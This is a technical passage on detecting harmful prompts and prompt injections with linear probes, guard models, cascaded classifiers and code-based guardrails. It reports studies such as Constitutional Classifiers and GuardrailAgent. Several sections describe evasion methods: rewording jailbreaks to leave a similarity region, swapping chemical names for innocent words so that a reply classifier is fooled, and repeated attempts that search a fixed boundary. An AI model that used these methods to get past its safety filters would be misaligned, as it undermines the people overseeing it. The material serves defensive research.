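All four probes looked nearly perfect on the ordinary test, which hid large differences between them. The probes differed even more on individual datasets. For example, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections placed in tool outputs, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

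A prompt's source can reveal its label. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe could do well just by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the dataset from Llama's hidden state 89% of the time. Even on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels, accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower on average when the dataset was left out of training.

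Fomin also measured how much each feature's weight depends on a single dataset. The features came from a sparse autoencoder. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, its retention is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature with a weight of 2.0 that falls to 0.1 without one of the datasets has a retention of 0.05. Of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama, 14 had a retention of at most one half. An auditor could use retention to find suspicious features, but removing them doesn't fix the problem. When Fomin switched off all 14, AUROC hardly changed, because other features made up for them.

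Fomin tried to remove information about the source directly, by deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on left-out data fell by 1.75 points. Detection rose by 21 points on one set of injections and fell by 34 on another. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify attacks, so deleting them also removes information about attacks. None of the seven remedies tested raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

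For the dose rule, the sources might be package leaflets, pharmacists' answers and chatbot logs. Each source should contain both forbidden and permitted texts, and the tester should leave out each source in turn. If pharmacists wrote all the forbidden examples, the region may detect pharmacists' writing style instead of violations of the rule.

### Training data, thresholds and token position

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B at its last layer, as did Fomin, so their results can be roughly compared. The first two rows below are from Wang and colleagues, and the other two are from Fomin.

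| Harmful training data | Token read | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Last | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| BeaverTailsEval | Last | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Many datasets | End of the user's message | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |
| Many datasets | End of the whole prompt | 97.7% | 65.0% | 0.4% |

Training data seems to explain much of the difference. Probes trained on many datasets caught more harmful prompts and flagged fewer harmless ones. Moving the threshold of the earlier probes couldn't achieve both. The false alarm rate may be slightly understated, because some harmless prompts appear in more than one dataset, so leaving Dolly out of training doesn't remove all of its prompts.

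AdvBench and HarmBench also resemble each other, and each was in the training data when the other was left out. When Fomin left out both, detection on the two sets together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Leaving out one dataset therefore tests how well a region works on a new source of familiar violations. To test it on a new kind of violation, a tester has to leave out the whole category.

Detection also depended on which token position was read. Reading the end of the whole prompt instead of the end of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0%, but lowered it from 71.4% to 29.1% on LLMail, a collection of injections in emails. This may be because the later position partly reflects whether the model is about to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues found, and models tend to refuse HarmBench's open requests more readily than instructions hidden in an email. No position was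 best for every dataset, so an engineer who picks one using a single benchmark may choose badly for the rest.

Thresholds account for another part of the disagreement. A probe can rank texts perfectly within each source even if no single threshold separates forbidden from permitted texts in all the sources, just as the metformin and lisinopril pairs needed different thresholds. Pooling such sources also lowers AUROC. If forbidden and permitted texts score 0.9 and 0.6 in one source and 0.5 and 0.2 in another, and the four groups are the same size, AUROC is 1 within each source but 0.75 when they are pooled.

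This happened to some extent in Fomin's experiment, where the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Lowering the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.01 for all the data raised the F1 score from 0.793 to 0.848. But ranking also failed on some datasets. Within one set of prompt injections, the AUROC was only 0.655, so no threshold would have worked well.

Wang and colleagues report results only for a fixed threshold, without AUROC. Llorente-Saguer's harmful-intent directions ranked HarmBench's prompts well without training on them. The two findings are compatible, partly because a method can rank prompts well even if its threshold is badly placed, and partly because Llorente-Saguer trained on AdvBench, which is much closer to HarmBench than ForbiddenQuestions is.

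### Asking the model to classify

If a model recognises harm when asked, a probe might do better by reading the hidden state just after the question. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a 29-token instruction after the user's message, asking the model to start its response by naming the message's class. They read the hidden state at the end of the instruction, then discarded the instruction before the model wrote its real reply, so the user never saw its effect.

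They tried several versions on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, training a new probe for each and leaving out one dataset at a time. One version called the classes "malicious" and "benign", while another called them "A" and "B" without explaining the letters. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, compared with adding nothing.

| Added instruction | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Gemma | Caught at 1% false positives, Llama | Caught at 1% false positives, Gemma |
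|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +24.2 |

Meaningless labels improved the ranking almost as much as real ones. This is possible because the probe still learns from correctly labelled prompts which side of its boundary is malicious. The instruction only has to make the hidden states easier to separate. However, asking Llama to classify by length, an unrelated criterion, lowered its AUROC by 1.6 points, so a request to classify isn't always enough. On Qwen, which started with higher scores, AUROC rose by only 0.6 to 1.2 points across the table's three conditions.

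At a strict threshold, the meaning of the labels mattered a great deal for Llama. On HarmBench, the "A or B" instruction raised AUROC from 0.809 to 0.900, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 24.2% to 4.5%. With the real labels, AUROC was 0.911 and the probe caught 44.8%. AUROC can rise while the share caught falls if a few harmless prompts get very high scores, because keeping false positives at 1% then requires a threshold that most harmful prompts don't reach.

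David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect true harmfulness. The results from Wang and colleagues suggest that probes respond to instruction patterns, and the added text is one of these patterns. A simpler option may be to let the model answer the question. When Fomin did this with Llama-3.1-8B, it caught 85.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and flagged 4.4% of harmless ones. But its answers depended heavily on how it was asked. Across four ways of asking, it caught between 11% and 93% of prompt injections, and with the one that caught the most, it also flagged 18.9% of harmless texts.

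### A short request in a long prompt

Length can make data unfamiliar even when the wording is ordinary. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for Gemini only on short prompts, then tested them on requests for help with a cyberattack surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 13.7% of the attack requests in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long prompts.

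Averaging explains the failure. If a 50-token request scores 4 per token and 899,950 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is −0.9997, almost the same as for code alone. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and keeps the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts.

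Taking the maximum score can cause false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to contain something harmless that scores highly. One variant that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. A designer can also train directly on long prompts, which worked about as well for Kramár and colleagues but took 22 times the resources.

In these experiments, Kramár and colleagues also set thresholds more realistically than in a test that measures detection at exactly 1% false positives. They chose each threshold using separate data that contained neither long prompts nor jailbreaks, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. An operator also has to set the threshold before the new kind of text arrives.

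Kramár and colleagues at Google included harmless security requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach, in their training data. They call these hard negatives. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of new prompts of this kind, far below the 40–80% that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest, although the prompts are different and only Google's probes were trained on such examples. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that became clear only over several messages. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

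### Rewording that keeps the verdict

Rewording changes how a half-space classifies a text only if it moves the text's score across the threshold. A test of rewording should therefore report both how often classifications changed and how close the original texts' scores were to the threshold.

Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on reworded text. They had a small language model write replies to prompts about social groups, paraphrase each reply, and discard paraphrases that it judged to have changed the meaning. The guard models then scored each version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Fewer than 1% of replies scoring at least 0.75 had a paraphrase that crossed the 0.5 threshold, compared with 36–75% of replies scoring 0.25 or less.

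Simple rewording often cleared a reply that the guard model had confidently flagged. This looks alarming, but the groups of flagged replies may have been small (one of the figures, 35.71%, is what 5 out of 14 would give), and some of the original flags were probably mistakes. For example, Llama Guard 3 scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. Neither sentence seems unsafe by itself, so the paraphrase probably corrected an error.

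Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested the judging model on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs the model accepted had been rated very similar. Requiring high confidence raised that percentage to 92%, but the model then accepted fewer than 7% of the very similar pairs. That percentage should be higher for deliberate paraphrases than for a mixture of related and unrelated sentences. Even so, anyone testing the dose rule should have people check the rewordings, since changing "500 mg twice a day" to "500 mg a day" changes the dose.

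### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos also used the paraphrases to train the guard models, without any human labels. If a reply's $n$ versions have safety scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$, training reduces their average distance from a common target $\hat p$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|$$

Using the mean as the target tended to push scores upwards, so the models flipped less often simply because they called more replies safe. Accuracy on BeaverTails' labelled replies fell by about 1%.

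Their own method bases the target on the distribution of the scores. It uses the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few look much less safe, and a value slightly below the median, such as the 40th percentile, if the scores are roughly symmetrical. For scores of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90, the target is the 25th percentile, 0.25, whereas the mean is 0.41. Training then pulls the outlier towards the group and keeps the reply on the unsafe side.

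With this target, the flip rate averaged over the confidence ranges fell from 28–51% to 7–25%, depending on the model. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three points for five models and stayed about the same for the sixth. But a model could be consistent and still wrong. The smaller ShieldGemma had the lowest flip rate after training, 6.5%, but judged only 49% of the BeaverTails replies correctly. Llama Guard, after training, scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.12 and its paraphrase at 0.44, so it now flagged both.

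The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. All six models flipped less often from confidently unsafe to safe. But three of them, including both sizes of Llama Guard, flipped more often from confidently safe to unsafe. For the larger Granite Guardian, the rate of these flips rose from 18.9% to 26.9% after training.

A flip rate can also fall without any change in verdicts. Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds by a constant to make its probabilities more realistic. Scores above 0.5 stay above 0.5, so no verdict changes. Yet it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate among replies scoring between 0.25 and 0.75 from 50% to 3%, because different replies now fell in that range. Rescaling $w$ and $b$ together can have the same effect with a half-space, so it's safer to compare flip rates over all the texts.

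A designer can also use paraphrases with an ordinary half-space. Adding several versions of each text to the training data increases the variation within each class along the directions that rewording affects, so linear discriminant analysis gives those directions less weight. The designer should also add minimal pairs, because if "is not 500 mg" is mistakenly included as a paraphrase of "is 500 mg", training for consistency will make the region insensitive to negation.

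### Rewording aimed at a similarity region

People may also reword a text on purpose to get it past a filter. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GuardrailAgent* on a system with several checks. The system first flags any prompt that is similar enough to stored jailbreaks, so this check is a region defined by nearness to examples. A language model then compares the remaining prompts with summaries of known attack strategies. Prompts that pass go to the chatbot, and another check examines its reply.

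Chang and colleagues had a language model reword 1,440 jailbreak prompts to try to move them out of the similarity region. The target chatbot was ChatGLM3-6B, which has fairly weak protections of its own.

| Outcome | Reworded prompts | Original prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Left the similarity region | 232 (16.1%) | Not reported |
| Passed the whole input check | 48 (3.3%) | 6.9% |
| Produced a harmful reply | 20 (1.4%) | 4.9% |

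About one prompt in six fell outside the region, but the language model's check stopped most of those. Rewording made the attacks less successful overall. Chang and colleagues suggest that moving a prompt away from known jailbreaks also weakens the features that made it work.

The 1.4% figure describes the whole system, so it is weak evidence of how well a similarity region would do alone. The test was also mild, since the prompts were reworded with only one of the checks in mind. An attacker who kept both versions of each prompt could use whichever worked, and would succeed at least as often as with the originals.

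### Why a fixed boundary invites search

A stored boundary classifies a given text the same way every time, so a wording that gets through will keep getting through until someone refits the boundary. The filter also accepts every text outside the boundary, whether it is just outside or far away.

A small flip rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If 2% of the rewordings of a forbidden text cross the boundary, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts crosses is $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, but anyone who can see which attempts succeed can use that to choose later ones, which usually helps. Training can also leave many such gaps, because a few thousand labelled texts constrain a boundary in thousands of dimensions only where those texts lie, and the same forbidden content can be worded in far more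 ways than anyone can label. Kramár and colleagues say that their improvements don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, which agrees with broader research on current safeguards.

Operators can respond by moving the boundary. GuardrailAgent adds a prompt to its store when the input check misses it but the output check catches the reply. Starting with an empty store, it raised its detection rate from 3.3% to 80% after processing about 90 attacks. It improved much faster on attacks that reuse a template than on attacks whose wording varies.

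Every stored example also enlarges the flagged region, and some examples don't belong there. The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts. One was a request for a simple debugging exercise for interns, which matched a stored "jailbreak" that was only a request for a chatbot to act as a coding mentor. An operator who adds examples automatically should therefore rerun the tests on harmless texts after each update, including texts with the new example's format but a different request.

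## Deciding what a region should enforce

What an operator should let a region do depends on its detection rate, its false-positive rate, how many messages break the rule, and what happens to a message after the region flags it.

### When violations are rare

At a 1% false-positive rate, Llorente-Saguer's directions for harmful intent caught 79.7% of harmful prompts on average. If 1,000 of a million messages broke the rule, a region with the same rates would catch 797 of them and wrongly flag 9,990 permitted messages, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

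If $\pi$ is the share of messages that break the rule, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{wrong flags}}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{d}{f}$$

Here that gives $\frac{1}{999}\times 79.7$, or about 0.08 correct flags for every false one. On a test set where half the texts are violations, the first factor is 1, so 99% of the same region's flags are correct. When violations are rare, even catching all 1,000 of them would raise the share of correct flags only to 9%. To make half the flags correct, the engineer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.08% while still catching as many violations.

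If the region blocks every message it flags, it stops 12.5 permitted messages for each violation it stops. That is worthwhile only if a violation does more than 12.5 times as much harm as a wrong block. Instructions for making a chemical weapon easily meet this condition. Stating the usual dose of metformin, which patients can read in the package leaflet, probably doesn't. Having people review the flagged messages instead, at one minute per flag, would take 180 hours for every million messages screened.

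### The region as a first filter

A cheaper arrangement is to let the region choose which messages get a slower and more accurate check. If the region costs $c_1$ per message, the second check costs $c_2$, and the region passes on a share $q$ of messages, the average cost is

$$c_1+q\,c_2$$

For a probe, $c_1$ is close to zero. With $q$ at 1.08%, as in the example, the second check does about 1/93 of the work it would do if it ran on all the traffic.

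Suppose the second check catches 95% of the violations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted messages, regardless of how the region classified them. The table compares four designs for the same million messages. The third design uses a lower threshold, so the region flags 94% of violations and 10% of permitted messages.

| Design | Messages given the second check | Violations stopped | Permitted messages blocked | Correct blocks |
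|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region alone | 0 | 797 | 9,990 | 7% |
| Region, then second check | 10,787 | 757 | 100 | 88% |
| Region with lower threshold, then second check | 100,840 | 893 | 999 | 47% |
| Second check alone | 1,000,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

The second check can't recover the 203 violations that the region misses, so the second design can stop at most 797. Lowering the threshold recovers many of them, but the second check then has to process more messages, including more permitted ones that it may wrongly stop. The real figures would probably be worse, because both stages may misclassify a harmless message that resembles a violation.

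Misses at the first stage are also hard to detect, since nobody examines the messages that the region passes. An operator can send a random sample of them to the second check, but the sample has to be large because, in the second design, 10,000 passed messages would contain only about two violations.

This division of labour changes which test results matter. A region that contains both "is 500 mg" and "is not 500 mg" shouldn't block anything by itself, but it can still be a good first filter, because it sends both texts to the second check. The same is true of a region that ignores exceptions. A region that misses reworded violations, or violations from a new source, is unsuitable for either blocking or filtering. Testers should therefore measure the share of violations, including reworded ones, that a first filter misses when its threshold is set to send no more messages than the second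 check can handle.

### Two filters in production

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses staged filtering against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its first system, which started from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may say. The researchers generated training texts from these rules, then trained one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge replies. The wording of a rule affects such a classifier only through the generated texts.

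According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Its reply classifier also judged each reply without seeing the prompt. Attackers exploited this by telling the model to replace chemical names with words such as "food flavorings", which made the reply look innocent by itself.

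In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", a language model that judges the reply together with the conversation. This increased compute by half, so they added a first-stage model, about a third of the size, that passed roughly 10% of exchanges on to the larger one. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the two stages use an average of $\frac13+0.1$, or 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The final system uses a linear probe as the first stage. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the average is about 0.055 units, about an eighth as much.

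For the exchanges it passes on, the probe also contributes to the verdict. The final score is

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

where each $z$ is a log-odds score for harm. Combining them helps because the probe's scores agree less closely with the exchange classifier's than those of a second language model do, so the two make different mistakes.

The probe has to score a reply while Claude is still writing it, but each training label describes a whole exchange. Giving every token that label, as in the Safety Polytope's training, would train the probe to treat even the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as forbidden. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and weight the training loss at position $t$ in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ is 1. A position with an averaged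 score of 2 then counts 148 times as much as one with an averaged score of −3. Training therefore concentrates on the highest-scoring positions, which are the part that already looks harmful in a harmful exchange and the worst false alarm in a harmless one.

The table gives their results for each stage of development.

| System | Added computation, relative to the first system | High-risk attacks found per million attempts | Production queries refused |
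|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate comes from a month-long "shadow deployment", a trial on real traffic, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of a million queries, the probe would pass on about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500, or 0.05%. Anthropic describes these as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define the rate as the share of all queries refused, which includes any correct refusals. Neither source reports how many were correct. If only ten queries in a million really sought help with such weapons, at most 2% of the refusals could be correct. That error rate may still be acceptable because the system refuses so few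 queries.

The probe mainly reduced the compute needed. The version with a small model in front refused slightly fewer queries, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. The refusal rate can therefore be low across all users but higher among chemists.

It is also unclear whether the probe made the system harder to attack. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk attack, defined as one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. At the previous version's rate, they would have had about a 50% chance of finding one or none. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme had found such attacks on the previous version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

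Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with two thresholds for Google's Gemini. It permits messages that a probe scores below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Even at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash. The upper threshold saves some calls to the model, but it also lets the probe block messages without another check. For the dose rule, a high score might only reflect the many drug names and numbers in a reply, so the operator would do better without an upper threshold.

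### Models that read the rule

A language model that reads the rule and the text together is the obvious second check. It can handle wording and exceptions that a region misses, though SafePyramid shows that it still makes mistakes when rules interact. A guard model trained on general harms is a poor substitute, because many rules have nothing to do with harm.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses PolicyGuardBench, a set of roughly 60,000 cases that each pair a written policy with a record of what a web-browsing agent did. The task is to decide whether the agent broke the policy. One policy forbids clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step. A system that always answers "no violation" would be right in about 57.6% of cases.

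| System | Accuracy | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 42.5% | 165 ms |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 54.6% | 40 ms |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.0% | 26 ms |
| PolicyGuard-4B, trained on the benchmark | 90.1% | 22.5 ms |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.5% | 305 ms |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 1,238 ms |

Llama Guard 3 flagged nearly everything, and its predecessor almost nothing. None of the seven safety guards beat the constant answer.

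Wen and colleagues trained a version of the small Qwen model, PolicyGuard-4B, to compare records with policies, and it shows that a model can do this well without being large or slow. When they left one of the five types of website out of training, its accuracy on that type averaged 90.8%, compared with 93.3% on familiar types. Most of its errors were missed violations, often of cumulative limits such as a total budget, which code could check by adding up the prices.

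The benchmark is of little use for comparing scores above 90%. A language model supplied most of the labels, and when people relabelled 287 of the cases, they agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. A judge that agreed perfectly with those people would therefore score about 90%. The general models in the table are also old, and current ones may well make fewer mistakes.

An operator with many rules can divide the work among specialised guards. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, built a router that sends each conversation to one or more of five guards, or to none if it looks harmless. On familiar sources, the largest version's average F1 score over 15 kinds of violation was 71.0%, compared with 70.5% for the best single guard. On unfamiliar sources, the scores were 30.4% and 28.9%. The gains are small, and, as with any first filter, no guard checks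 a harmful conversation that the router mistakes for harmless.

### Facts that code can check

If a rule depends on facts the software already holds, ordinary code can apply it exactly. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call code checks of this kind symbolic guardrails. They studied agents that act by calling tools, such as a function that cancels an airline ticket. Before that function runs, a guardrail can compare the user's identity with the name on the ticket and reject the call if the two don't match.

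Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks. Without guardrails in code, the agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of runs, even though their instructions stated the policy. With the guardrails, the agents broke none, because the code rejects every call that would violate an enforceable requirement.

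The guardrails didn't make the agents less useful. In the airline tests, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 36% to 48% and GPT-5's from 68% to 70%, though these tests were too small to confirm an improvement. The in-car assistant's rise from 59% to 72% was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error message helps because the agent can use it to see what was wrong with the call and try something else.

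The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation, and words that need interpretation. Under one of them, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. A programmer could instead block compensation until the user types the exact word "compensation". The software would apply that rule perfectly, but it is a different rule, since it would turn away a customer who asks for "some money back".

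The 74% figure probably doesn't apply to chatbots, because their replies are free text, without the labelled fields that code can compare in a tool call. If a hospital's chatbot looked up doses through a tool, code could refuse the call for anyone who isn't a verified clinician. But the language model has probably learned metformin's usual dose in training and could state it without calling the tool, so something would still have to check the reply.

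In *SHIELDAGENT*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) try to extend logical checks to rules of this kind. They use a language model to extract rules from policy documents and translate them into temporal logic. When a web agent is about to act, their system retrieves the rules for that type of action. It then uses language models and other tools to decide whether facts such as "the user has consented" are true, and runs code that checks each rule.

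The final verdict is less strict than the logic suggests. Each rule $r$ has a learned weight $\theta_r$, and the system gives a situation a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{r\ \text{satisfied}}\theta_r\Big)$$

The system allows the action if acting is at least as probable as not acting, within a tolerance that the operator sets. The weights reduce false alarms from badly extracted rules, but they also mean an action can break one rule and still go ahead because it satisfies others.

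On the developers' own benchmark, ShieldAgent's accuracy was 90.4% and 91.7% for two kinds of attack, with an average false-positive rate of 4.8%. It also identified 90.1% of the rules that the agents had broken. Hong and colleagues object that it can't guarantee anything, because it relies on language models to retrieve and carry out the checks. The code may apply "permitted if the user has consented" correctly and still give the wrong verdict if a model was wrong about whether the user consented. ShieldAgent also took 31 to 34 seconds per case, so a busy service would need to run a much faster filter first.

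### A limit on every kind of guard

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that no guard can perfectly enforce certain policies. In their model, a policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts, and a guard is any computable procedure that reads a prompt and an output and either blocks the output or passes it. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the language model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for every text, whether it is forbidden.

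If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists and we want to know whether a text $w$ is forbidden. We try every combination of prompt and random choices until the language model produces $w$. The search ends because the model can produce every text. The guard's verdict on $w$ for that prompt is the answer, so the policy is decidable.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a list, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

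One undecidable policy forbids any program that would ever perform a harmful action when run. An algorithm that could identify every such program could also determine whether any given program finishes, by checking a second program that runs the given one and performs the harmful action only if it finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it for every program.

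The proof applies to any computable guard, whether it is an encoder followed by a boundary check or a language model that reads the rule, however capable. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer one to the other. A specific objection to regions is that two texts with different verdicts may have the same vector, or nearly the same one.

The theorem also has little direct relevance to a real chatbot. If the chatbot's replies have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so an exact guard exists in principle as an enormous list. The proof doesn't show that errors are common either. Amer and colleagues point out that for any pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one, even if the policy is undecidable. The dose rule forbids a reply for one user and permits the same reply for another, so it doesn't define a fixed set of texts.

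They advise writing a requirement as a tolerated error rate for a stated use and a stated attacker. The attacker needs a separate figure because a low average error doesn't imply a low error on texts that someone has chosen to get through. If attackers send a share $\alpha$ of messages, succeed with probability $\sigma$ and cause a loss of at least $\lambda$ each time, the expected loss per message is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success is as bad as wrongly blocking 1,000 messages. The expected loss is then the same as from wrongly blocking 5% of all messages.

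Exact enforcement is sometimes possible for actions when it isn't for texts. If a policy lists the harmful actions, a monitor that can check and block every action before it happens can enforce the policy exactly. It only has to check whether the next action is on the list, not predict what a program will do.

### Dividing up the dose rule

The operator can give each part of the dose rule to the component that handles it best.

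| Part of the rule | Component | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the user a verified clinician? | Lookup in the account record | The record settles it, and the user's own claims can't change it |
| Might the reply be about a drug's dose? | Region with a low threshold | It has to screen many replies cheaply, and wrong flags only cost a second check |
| Does the reply state a dose, and of which drug? | Language model that reads the rule, the conversation and the reply | The answer depends on negation, scope and earlier messages |
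| Is the drug prescription-only? | Lookup in the country's medicines register | The law changes, and an updated register reflects the change |
| Is the purpose exempt, if the hospital adds an exemption? | Language model, with a person for unclear cases | No record contains the user's purpose |

The system should look up the user's status first, because a reply to a verified clinician needs no further check. Under the current rule, the user's purpose makes no difference, so the language model should be instructed to ignore claims that the user is writing a novel. If the hospital later exempts fiction, it will have to decide how much evidence to require before allowing the reply, because anyone can claim to be writing a novel.

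Of the five test cases, the lookup permits the clinician's reply before it reaches the region. The region should flag the base case, the negation and the nurse in the novel, since all three are about metformin's dose. The language model then permits the negation and finds a stated dose in the other two, and the register confirms that metformin needs a prescription. The paraphrase, which uses the words "half a gram", is the risky case because no later check will run if the region doesn't flag it. The operator should therefore set the region's threshold using many replies worded like it.
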